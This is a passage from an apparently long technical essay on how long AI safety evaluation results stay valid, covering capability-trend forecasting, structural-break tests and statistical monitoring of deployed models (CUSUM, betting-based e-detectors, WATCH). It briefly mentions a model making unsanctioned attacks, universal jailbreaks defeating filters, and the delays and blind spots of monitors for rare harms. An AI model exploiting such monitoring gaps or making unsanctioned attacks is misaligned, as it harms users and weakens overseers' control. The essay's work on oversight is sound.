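The formula doesn't apply to a fixed model's tendencies, because they have no growth rate. If a model does not deceive its users in March, there is no trend that will make it deceive them by December. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra made more unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models shows that tendencies don't change steadily across a series of models either. Safeguard results also fit the formula poorly. A universal jailbreak defeats the filters all at once, so the risk is better described as a hazard, meaning the chance of failure in a given period,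 than as a shrinking margin.

### A worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one capability score. GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores about 162. Epoch AI calculates that the best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

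Suppose a developer's best model scores 10 points below the level at which its safety conclusion would fail. If the developer's best score rises by 14 points a year, the conclusion lasts 10/14 of a year, or 8.6 months. At 28 points a year, it lasts 4.3 months.

A rate of 28 is plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reported that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret what they had seen.

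The margin is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's ECI score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the score could be off by about 3 points either way. The danger level is even harder to establish, because no one has shown at what ECI score a model starts to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. A developer would have to estimate that score from separate tests.

One convenient way to combine the two uncertainties is to treat m and g as independent and to express each error as a multiple. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that its estimate of m is within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, and equally confident about g. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution (the usual bell curve, applied to logarithms), each has a spread of ln(1.5)/1.645, or about 0.25. The spread of the ratio is

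s = √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35

and the date that the result has a 90% chance of outlasting is

T₁₀ = (m/g) × e^(−1.28s) ≈ 0.64 × m/g

| Rate of progress | Central forecast | Cautious expiry date (90% chance of lasting longer) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 8.6 months | 5.5 months |
| 28 points a year | 4.3 months | 2.7 months |

If a result's expiry date is set at the median forecast, the result has an even chance of going stale before then. The printed date should therefore be a more cautious one, such as the tenth percentile of the forecast, and a developer facing worse consequences should choose a lower percentile.

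### Rulers that stretch

Dividing m by g makes sense only if a step along the scale takes about as long at the top of the margin as at the bottom. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that this fails over part of the range of METR's time horizons. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. A model therefore moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin that spans the flat region will disappear sooner than the average doubling time suggests.

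The measured level can also be wrong while the trend is right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move an expiry date by more than five months if the doubling time is 135 days. The error would partly cancel if the developer set its danger level relative to another model scored on the same tasks, but not if it set the level at, say, a 40-hour human project.

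The choice of success rate matters as well. METR (2026) gives the horizon at which a model succeeds with probability p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a 3-hour horizon at 80%. An evaluator who decides that an attacker needs 80% reliability instead of 50% has found two extra doublings of margin without learning anything new about the model.

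### Cotra's 2026 forecast

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If that pace held, the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent progress looked faster, but Cotra could not tell whether the trend had really changed, so she raised her median forecast only to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

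Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 three weeks later, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. A smooth rise from five hours in mid-January to 24 hours at the end of the year would have reached 12 hours in late July. By 5 March, Cotra (2026) had called the software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

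The estimate for Opus 4.6 is weak evidence by itself because its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5. Cotra relied more on the task results. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than its authors expected.

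Suppose a developer had used the January forecast to set an expiry date for a safety conclusion that would fail once models reached a 40-hour horizon. At Cotra's 80th percentile, models would reach that level at the end of December, so the developer could have published 31 December as the expiry date, with an 80% chance that the conclusion would hold until then. On the path Cotra expected in March, from 12 hours to 100, models would reach 40 hours in late August. Choosing a cautious percentile offered little protection because it only accounted for the spread of outcomes around a trend that was itself in doubt.

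Measurements may not show which forecast was closer. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Forecasting an expiry date requires a scale that still works near the capability level considered dangerous, and evaluators may lack one for long software tasks.

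### Why trend forecasts fail

Economists have studied this kind of failure for decades, because the relationships in their models keep changing. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) argue in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that leaving variables out of a model does surprisingly little harm by itself. For example, a straight line through past ECI scores ignores computing power, research staff and training data. As long as those inputs keep behaving as they have, the line will forecast about as well as it fitted the past.

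Trouble comes from a location shift, a change in the average value around which a series moves. Write the gain in capability each quarter as an average θ plus random noise. A forecaster who knows θ exactly is right on average until the average changes to θ*. From then on the forecasts are wrong by

θ* − θ

on average, every quarter and in the same direction, until the forecaster changes the estimate. Castle and colleagues contrast this with a change in the other parameters of a regression, such as how strongly output responds to interest rates. If the average stays put, those changes make the forecasts noisier without pushing them systematically to one side.

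A faster pace of AI progress is a location shift in the growth rate, and its effect on the level of capability accumulates. If the pace rises from 14 to 28 points a year on the day after the test, the 10-point margin is gone in 4.3 months, when the old forecast still shows 5 points left. Something the forecaster left out can also cause the shift. If investment in computing power suddenly grows faster, a trend line that omits computing power starts to fail, even though it worked well before.

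However, *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2022) concludes that breaks in a forecasting model's parameters are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for its performance to change. Two shifts can offset each other, for example if algorithms start improving faster just as the growth of computing power slows. A forecast could also fail without any break in the underlying process. Fithian's flat region suggests that an AI model improving at a constant pace would appear to speed up as it passed through the 2-to-30-minute range. Someone setting an expiry date therefore needs to know whether the forecast still works, regardless of whether the parameters have changed.

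### How much old data to keep

Clements and Hendry, in *Forecasting with Breaks*, distinguish breaks that happen after the forecaster announces a forecast from breaks already in the data. The forecaster can respond to a break in the data by changing which observations to use, but can only allow for a later break by choosing an earlier expiry date.

The obvious response is to throw away everything from before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this is often a mistake. Old data bias the estimate towards the old pace, but they also average out noise. Suppose the forecaster estimates the current pace by averaging v₁ quarters from before the break and v₂ from after it, that the average gain changed by Δ, and that each quarter's gain has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the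 estimate is

(v₁/(v₁ + v₂))² × Δ² + σ²/(v₁ + v₂)

The first term is the squared bias, which rises as the forecaster keeps more old quarters, and the second is the variance, which falls. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the formula, converted to points a year) when there are three quarters of data since the break and the noise is 2 points a quarter.

| Old quarters kept | Pace rose from 14 to 18 | Pace rose from 14 to 28 |
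|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 11.4 |

Old data improve the forecast after a small change in pace but make it much worse after a doubling. A forecaster who kept all 12 old quarters would then estimate a pace of about 17 points a year on average, and would expect the 10-point margin to last seven months when it would really last 4.3. Pesaran and Timmermann find that it is best to keep more old data when the break is small, when it is recent, and when the noise increased at the break.

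Their criterion treats an overestimate as no worse than an underestimate. A developer has reason to disagree, since an expiry date that is too early leads to one unnecessary test, while one that is too late leaves people relying on a stale result. This is a reason to keep less old data than the formula recommends if the pace may have risen.

The forecast expiry date depends heavily on which period of data the analyst uses. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 135 days using data from 2025, 185 days using data from 2024, and 210 days using the longer record. A margin of two doublings would therefore last 270, 370 or 420 days, a difference of up to five months due entirely to the choice of data. Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026 and settled on a rate between the long-run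 trend and the recent one.

Pesaran and Timmermann propose ways to avoid relying on one window. The forecaster can test several windows on past data and keep the one that would have predicted best, or combine the forecasts from all of them, either equally or with more weight on those that did well. They expect combining to work better when breaks are small and hard to date. They also advise that a window contain at least two or three observations for every quantity the forecaster estimates. A straight line has a slope and an intercept, so it needs four to six points. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models grew by one about every 53 days up to June 2026, so four to six new points would take seven to ten months at that rate.

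Castle and colleagues favour methods that adapt quickly without anyone having to find the break, such as starting each forecast from the latest observation instead of the fitted line, or forecasting the next change from the most recent one. They describe these methods as a form of insurance, since they protect against a run of errors in one direction but are less accurate in normal times. Epoch AI's scores show how large the loss of accuracy can be. Between GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, the record rose by 3.2 points in 49 days, or about 24 points a year. Over the next 47 days, up to Claude Fable 5, it rose by 0.8 points, or 6 a year. A forecaster using only the latest change would have predicted in April that a 10-point margin would last five months, and in June that it would last 20 months. Given the uncertainty in each score, most of that swing could be noise.

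### Switching between regimes

A forecaster can also consider both the old pace and a new one, and assign a probability to each. James Hamilton introduced the standard method in 1989 to describe the American business cycle. In his model, the economy is in one of two regimes, expansion or recession, each with its own average growth rate, and has a fixed probability of switching each quarter. Economists can't observe the regime directly, so they use the model to infer it from the growth figures.

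Each quarter, the forecaster first allows for the chance that the regime has switched since the last one, then uses Bayes' rule to update on the new figure. Suppose AI progress has a slow regime of 3.5 ECI points a quarter and a fast one of 7, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the forecaster starts with a 10% probability on the fast regime. A gain of 6 points in the next quarter is 1.93 times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1.93:9, a probability of about 18%. With a 5% chance of switching in either direction each quarter, a second gain of 6 raises the probability to 34% and a third raises it to 51%, so the forecaster is still undecided after nine months of rapid progress.

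An expiry date can reflect the probability of a faster pace long before that probability is decisive. If there is a one-third chance that the pace is 28 points a year and a two-thirds chance that it is 14, with the uncertainty about m and g unchanged, the central forecast for a 10-point margin falls from 8.6 months to 7.0. The cautious date falls proportionally further, from 5.5 months to 3.5. Most early failures occur at the faster pace, so even a modest probability of it strongly affects the low quantiles.

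Hamilton could learn from several recessions, but the history of AI benchmarks contains at most a few changes of pace, so the forecaster has to estimate the fast regime's growth rate and the chance of switching largely by judgement. The forecast also depends on the future resembling one of the model's regimes. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, progress could settle at a pace unlike that of any past regime, and a forecaster who had allowed only for rates of 14 and 28 would again be late.

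### Testing for a break after the fact

The most direct way to check a forecast is to examine its own record. *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) defines a forecast breakdown as performance on new data that is significantly worse than performance on the data used to fit the model. The forecaster subtracts the average error on the old data from each new error and checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. If a trend line's average squared error was 1 during fitting and 7.5 over the next year, the average difference is 6.5. Giacomini and Rossi found such a breakdown in forecasts of American inflation from the Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment, and connected it partly to changes in how the Federal Reserve set policy. An evaluator could use the same method to detect that its expiry dates had become less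 accurate, but not to identify the cause.

To find out whether the pace itself changed, statisticians use tests for structural breaks. The economist Gregory Chow published the basic one in 1960, for cases where the analyst knows in advance when the break might have happened. The analyst fits one model to all the data, then fits separate models before and after the suspected date, and checks whether splitting the data improves the fit by more than chance would. Take these invented gains in ECI points over 12 quarters:

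- Quarters 1 to 6: 2, 5, 4, 1, 6, 3 (average 3.5, or 14 points a year)
- Quarters 7 to 12: 8, 5, 9, 6, 4, 10 (average 7, or 28 points a year)

The model here is simply a constant average gain, and the test goes as follows.

1. Find the average of all 12 quarters, which is 5.25. Square each quarter's distance from it and add the squares. The total, S, is 82.25.
2. Do the same for the first six quarters around their own average, which gives S₁ = 17.5.
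3. Do the same for the last six, which gives S₂ = 28.
4. Calculate the F-statistic, where n is the number of observations and k the number of quantities estimated in each model:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

With n = 12 and k = 1, the numerator is 36.75 and the denominator is 45.5/10, or 4.55, so F is 8.08. If the pace had not changed and the noise was normal, F would exceed 4.96 only 5% of the time, so the analyst can reject a constant pace at the 5% level.

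That conclusion holds only if the analyst chose quarter 6 for some reason other than the data, such as a new training method that developers adopted then. Analysts more often look at the chart, see where the line seems to bend and test there, which makes a false positive more likely. With at least two quarters required on each side, the series above has nine possible break dates. If the nine tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold 37% of the time even if there were no break. The tests share data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

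Donald Andrews solved this problem in 1993 with the sup-F test. The analyst leaves out dates near either end of the series, usually the first and last 15% of observations, calculates the Chow statistic at every remaining date and takes the largest. Andrews worked out how large this maximum tends to be when nothing has changed. For a single average, the 5% critical value is about 8.7 instead of 4.96. In the example, the largest statistic is at quarter 6, but its value of 8.08 is below the stricter threshold. An analyst who did not know the date beforehand therefore could not call the break significant, even with three years of data and an exact doubling of the average pace.

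The critical value of 8.7 comes from theory for long series, so an analyst with 12 observations should simulate a value for that sample size. Andrews's values also don't strictly apply to a line fitted to a rising score, which is one reason to test the quarterly gains. In those gains, a lasting rise in pace shows up as an increase in every later quarter, whereas a one-off jump in capability produces a single large gain. Either can bring the current expiry date forward by the same amount. After a sudden jump of 5 points, the remaining 5 points of a 10-point margin last 4.3 months at the old pace, the same time that 10 points last at double the pace. The next result would expire at different times, because a new 10-point margin would last 8.6 months after a jump but only 4.3 months at double the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that a jump and a faster pace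 occurred together for reasoning models.

A series can also break more than once. If the pace doubles and later falls back, a test for one break may miss both changes, because any single split puts fast and slow quarters on the same side. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the usual method for this case in papers from 1998 and 2003. The analyst sets a minimum segment length and calculates the sum of squares for every possible segment, of which a 12-quarter series has at most 78. An efficient search then finds the combination of segments with the smallest total for each number of breaks. More breaks always improve the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for stopping. In the sequential version, the analyst tests the whole series for a break, divides it there if the test is significant, and keeps testing the resulting segments until none shows a significant break. The critical values rise with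 the number of segments, since each segment adds another chance of a false finding.

None of these methods can detect much with only a dozen observations. In a series like the example, with noise of 2 points a quarter, the difference between two six-quarter averages has a standard error of 1.15 points a quarter, or 4.6 a year. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, a Chow test at the correct date would detect the change about 78% of the time. If the pace rose from 14 to 21, the test would detect it only about 28% of the time, even though a 10-point margin would then last 5.7 months instead of 8.6. Having to search for the date lowers both detection rates, and allowing for several breaks leaves only a few observations in each segment. Measuring more often helps less than it seems to, because successive scores on the same benchmarks share many errors.

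A developer therefore shouldn't keep the old rate just because a break test found no significant change. In the example, averaging all 12 quarters gives 21 points a year and an expiry date 5.7 months away, while averaging the last six gives 28 points a year and 4.3 months. If the developer uses the earlier date and it turns out to be wrong, they will have retested about six weeks too soon, which is usually less harmful than relying on an expired result.

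## The case for continuous statistical monitoring

A break test on quarterly benchmark scores has only about a dozen observations, while a deployed AI system can produce thousands a day. Supporters of continuous monitoring want to use this deployment data to decide when a safety result has expired. The operator tracks a measure of safe behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and relies on the original result until a statistical alarm goes off.

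The data can come from live traffic or from a fixed test set that the operator re-runs on a schedule. Live traffic reflects changes in both the system and its users, but someone has to judge whether each response was a failure. In a fixed set, such as a few hundred biology requests that the model should refuse, the right answers are known in advance. Re-running it every night would reveal a loosened filter or an unannounced model update, but not a new kind of user or a jailbreak that isn't in the set.

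### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

The operator might compare the failure rate since launch with the rate in the original evaluation, using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. Repeating the test as data accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm, just as trying many break dates does. If the true failure rate hasn't changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 evenly spaced tests and about 32% after 50.

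An ordinary break test repeated on each new observation will eventually find a nonexistent break "with probability one", according to *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, Stinchcombe and White, 1996). Chu and colleagues trace this to the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a random average strays from its true value. Measured in standard errors, the largest deviations keep growing very slowly as data arrive, so they eventually cross any fixed threshold.

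Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated random yes-or-no data with a true "yes" rate of 60% and calculated a standard lower bound on that rate, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they calculated it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recalculated it as data came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

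A crude remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks, for example by giving half of the 5% to the first look, a quarter to the second and so on. The tenth result would then have to be significant at about the 0.005% level. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that under this scheme the estimate did not become more precise as data accumulated. The correction is too severe because it ignores that each look uses nearly the same data as the last.

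### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a procedure designed for continuous use, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out its modern form. Each observation x gets a score that compares its probability after the change, f₁(x), with its probability before, f₀(x):

ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

The score is positive if the observation is more likely after the change. The procedure keeps a running total that can't fall below zero,

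Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

and raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold b.

Suppose a model wrongly answers 1% of the harmful requests in a test, and the operator wants to know if that rate rises to 3%. A failure scores ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, and a correct refusal scores ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.0204.

1. Start the total at zero.
2. Add 1.10 for each failure and subtract 0.0204 for each refusal.
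3. If the total drops below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 9.21, a threshold explained below.

Each failure raises the total by as much as 54 refusals lower it. The total therefore keeps returning to zero at the old rate of about one failure per 100 prompts, but climbs at the new rate of about one per 33. Without the reset to zero, a long run of refusals would build up a large negative total, which later failures would have to offset before they could trigger an alarm.

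An older tool, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest observation with a limit. It detects large, sudden changes, but it would be useless here if applied to single prompts, because one failure is weak evidence that the rate has tripled.

### The delay before an alarm

A lower threshold brings true alarms sooner but causes more false ones. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with noisy data whose average changes at observation 500, by too little to see by eye. CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but gave a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1.

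Statisticians measure false alarms by the average run length, A, which is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and its alarm. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed comparing procedures that have at least a given average run length by their worst average delay, over every possible time of change and every possible history before it. He proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible performance by this standard as false alarms become rarer. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for the problem. Later researchers showed that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal.

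With the threshold b = ln A, the delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln A / D

where D is the average score per observation after the change. It is also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much information each observation carries about whether the change has happened. In the refusal example,

D = 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 prompts, ln A is 9.21 and the delay is 9.21/0.0132, or about 700 prompts. At 100 test prompts a night, that is a week. The model will have failed about 21 times by then, compared with the 7 failures expected at the old rate.

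Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 175 prompts to the detection delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of A. The size of the change affects the delay far more. A rise from 1% to 10% takes about 64 prompts to detect, while a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,400.

These figures assume that the operator knows the old rate exactly. If the original evaluation found 10 failures in 1,000 prompts, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 1.7%. A monitor that has to show that the rate exceeds 1.7% will need about 2,200 prompts to detect a rise to 3%, three times as many. A larger original evaluation therefore lets the monitor detect a rise sooner.

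### Monitoring a regression

Some variation in the failure rate has known causes. If a model fails more often in certain languages, its overall failure rate will rise when those languages make up a larger share of its use, even if the model hasn't changed. An operator can allow for this by fitting a regression that predicts each week's failure rate from the mix of languages and topics, then looking for changes in the relationship it estimates.

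Chu and colleagues developed two procedures for this. Both begin with a historical period during which the relationship was stable. Their CUSUM procedure adds up the prediction errors as new data arrive, while their fluctuation procedure re-estimates the regression and checks how far its coefficients have moved. To allow for unlimited looks, the boundary for an alarm widens over time. One boundary of this kind, measured in standard errors, is

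√(a² + ln(n/m))

where m is the number of observations at the first look and n the number so far. With a² = 7.78, the chance of ever crossing it when nothing has changed is about 5%. The operator needs a deviation of 2.8 standard errors at the first look and 3.2 once the data have grown tenfold, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 5% test.

The fluctuation procedure reacts slowly to late changes because its estimates use all the data so far. If the failure rate jumps after 100 stable weeks, then ten weeks later only one-eleventh of the data reflects the new rate. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) proposed tests based on a moving window instead. In their simulations, these compared favourably with the earlier test when the change came late.

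### Betting that something has changed

Basic CUSUM needs exact probabilities for the observations, but real failure rates vary from day to day. A newer family of methods makes much weaker assumptions. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains these methods through betting. A bettor starts with $1 and repeatedly bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the bettor can't expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence that the claim is false.

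In the refusal example, the bettor's money triples after each failure and shrinks by a factor of 0.9798 after each refusal. At a failure rate of 1% the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.9798, which equals 1, so the bet is fair. Statisticians call the bettor's wealth Mₜ a test martingale. It starts at 1 and never becomes negative, and if nothing has changed, its expected next value is its current value. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that such a process ever becomes large:

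P(Mₜ ≥ c at any time) ≤ 1/c

An operator who raises an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often anyone checks. If the true failure rate is 3%, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows by an average of 0.0132 per prompt, which is the D in the delay formula.

An e-process extends this idea to claims that cover many possibilities, such as "the failure rate is never above 1%". Its expected value is at most 1 under every possibility the claim allows, no matter when the operator chooses to stop. The failure rate can therefore vary from day to day without causing extra false alarms, as long as it stays at or below 1%.

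A single bet is poor at detecting a change that comes late, because the bettor loses money while nothing is happening. After 10,000 prompts at the old 1% rate, the bettor would typically have about e⁻⁹² dollars left. It would take 7,000 prompts at the new rate just to get back to $1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new $1 bet at every observation. If Lₙ is the multiplier for observation n, the total value of all the bets is

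Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

and the operator raises an alarm when Mₙ reaches A. While nothing has changed, each new bet adds at most $1 to the expected total, so the expected total at the time of the alarm cannot exceed the expected number of observations. The total at the alarm is at least A, which means that the average wait for a false alarm is at least A observations. Tracking only the most valuable bet, instead of the sum, gives a version of CUSUM.

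An e-detector gives a weaker guarantee than Ville's inequality gives for a single bet. It limits how often false alarms occur, but it will usually raise one eventually. Shin and colleagues show that the operator can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by placing smaller stakes on later bets, but a change then takes longer to detect the longer the system has run before it.

The operator rarely knows what the new failure rate will be, so Shin and colleagues average several bets tuned to different rates. They tried the method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose chance of winning varied with form and injuries. They set it to average at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, and it raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, LeBron James's first after returning to the team. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change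 detection* (2026) extends the approach to cases where both the old and the new behaviour are unknown.

The guarantee also slows detection. In the refusal example, if the old rate is exactly 1% and prompts are independent, a CUSUM threshold of about 4.2 is enough to keep false alarms to one per 10,000 prompts, and it cuts the delay from about 700 prompts to about 280. Shin and colleagues recommend the more cautious threshold when behaviour before the change varies, because a tighter valid one is hard to calculate.

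Agents, which carry out long tasks using tools, are also harder to monitor. An agent that has broken one rule may be more likely to break another in the same task, so 200 tool calls in one task are not 200 independent observations. Counting every call separately could make one bad task look like a general change. Counting each task once avoids this but leaves far fewer observations.

### Rare harms

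Monitoring works much less well for the failures that matter most. Suppose a system causes some serious harm in one use per million, and the rate doubles to two per million. The information per use is then only about 0.386 millionths of a nat. If the operator accepts one false alarm per billion uses, ln A is 20.7 and the delay is

20.7 / 0.000000386 ≈ 54 million uses

Monitoring would trigger an alarm in less than a week for a service with 10 million uses a day. For a service with 100,000 uses a day, it would take about 18 months, which is longer than many models stay deployed.

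More traffic shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the harm done before the alarm. At the new rate, 54 million uses lead to about 107 harmful incidents. For any rare harm whose rate is multiplied by r, the expected number of incidents before the alarm is about

r × ln A / (r ln r − r + 1)

which does not depend on how rare the harm was to begin with.

| New rate, from one in a million | Uses before the alarm | Harmful incidents before the alarm |
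|---|---|---|
| Two in a million | 54 million | 107 |
| Ten in a million | 1.5 million | 15 |
| One hundred in a million | 57,000 | 6 |

If the old rate is known exactly, a tighter threshold cuts the delay in detecting a doubling to about 12 million uses and 25 incidents. That could be acceptable if each incident were bad medical advice that a doctor later corrected, but it would be far too late if each were a mass-casualty attack. An operator can't rely on counting catastrophes to learn that a safety result has expired, because those are the events the result was supposed to rule out.

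Operators can instead monitor a more common event that they expect to precede the harm, such as attempts to get weapons advice or near misses that a filter caught. If the rate of attempts rises from 1% to 3%, the alarm comes within about 700 prompts, as in the refusal example. This approach relies on a stable link between the warning sign and the harm, which the monitor does not test. A new jailbreak that evades the filter could reduce the number of blocked requests, so operators should also investigate an unexplained fall.

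### Monitors for machine-learning models

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed an alarm for deployed classifiers that responds only to harmful changes. Before release, the operator uses held-back data with known answers to calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate. After release, the operator keeps updating a lower bound on the average error rate so far, using a method that stays valid under continuous monitoring. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a preset tolerance.

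They tested it on a network trained to read clean images of handwritten digits. They fed the network blurred, shifted or scribbled-over images in batches of 50 and tested for a 10% rise in its error rate. Only the shifted images consistently raised the error rate that much, although they look the least altered to a person. In another test, on photographs obscured by three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently reduced performance by a significant amount.

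Because this version tracks the average error rate since launch, it can be slow to detect a recent change after a long good record. Suppose a system handles 100,000 prompts with a 1% error rate, the rate then rises to 3%, and the tolerance is an increase of one percentage point. The average since launch does not reach the 2% limit until the system has handled another 100,000 prompts. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a change-detection version that avoids this delay by starting a new test at each observation, but it needs much more computation.

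*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to detect change. The method scores each new case by how badly the model's prediction missed the true answer, then ranks that score among scores from earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the method bets that the ranks will be uneven. When the inputs shift, it reweights the earlier cases to resemble the new ones, and it raises an alarm only if the ranks remain uneven.

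The table compares average detection delays over 200 runs on three datasets, covering medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials, after the relationship between the inputs and the answers was deliberately changed. The results in the first two columns use a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and those in the last two allow one false alarm per 20,000 observations on average.

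| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, one per 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, one per 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the stricter limit on false alarms. Under the looser limit, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data, so most of the advantage disappears for an operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory by adding a missing assumption, but this does not affect the experiments. The experiments all used tables of numbers or small images, and a language model's answers are much harder to score.

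### Changes that do no harm

A shift in the inputs is easy to detect without labels, but it does not necessarily make the system less safe. In one of Prinster and colleagues' experiments on the medical-spending data, a standard betting method raised an alarm after a shift that had made the model's predictions more reliable. WATCH adapted to the shift and did not raise an alarm. On photographs, the standard method also raised an alarm after a slight change in brightness, while WATCH did so only when the change was severe and affected most of the images.

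For a safety evaluation, though, even a harmless shift in inputs can matter, because the result is based on assumptions about deployment conditions. If a model tested in English starts getting many requests in Swahili, the original result doesn't cover them, even if no one has found any failures. The sensible response is to test the model in Swahili, which is much cheaper than withdrawing it. Operators should therefore plan different responses to a change in inputs and a rise in failures.

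### Slow or unreliable labels

Most of these methods require each response to be labeled as a failure or not, but *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that these labels are usually unavailable when the operator has to make a decision. If reviewers take two weeks to check a response, a change that would take one week to detect with immediate labels takes three.

A second model can estimate the missing labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, replaces true errors with estimated ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to control false alarms. The estimates don't have to be perfect. The paper reports good detection on real datasets with several kinds of shift. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object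 that guarantees for methods without true labels depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The change that makes the main model fail could also make the second model miss the failures.

Zhang and colleagues combine many machine-made labels with a few true ones. In the simplest version of their estimate,

failure rate ≈ judge's rate on unlabelled responses + (true rate − judge's rate) on labelled responses

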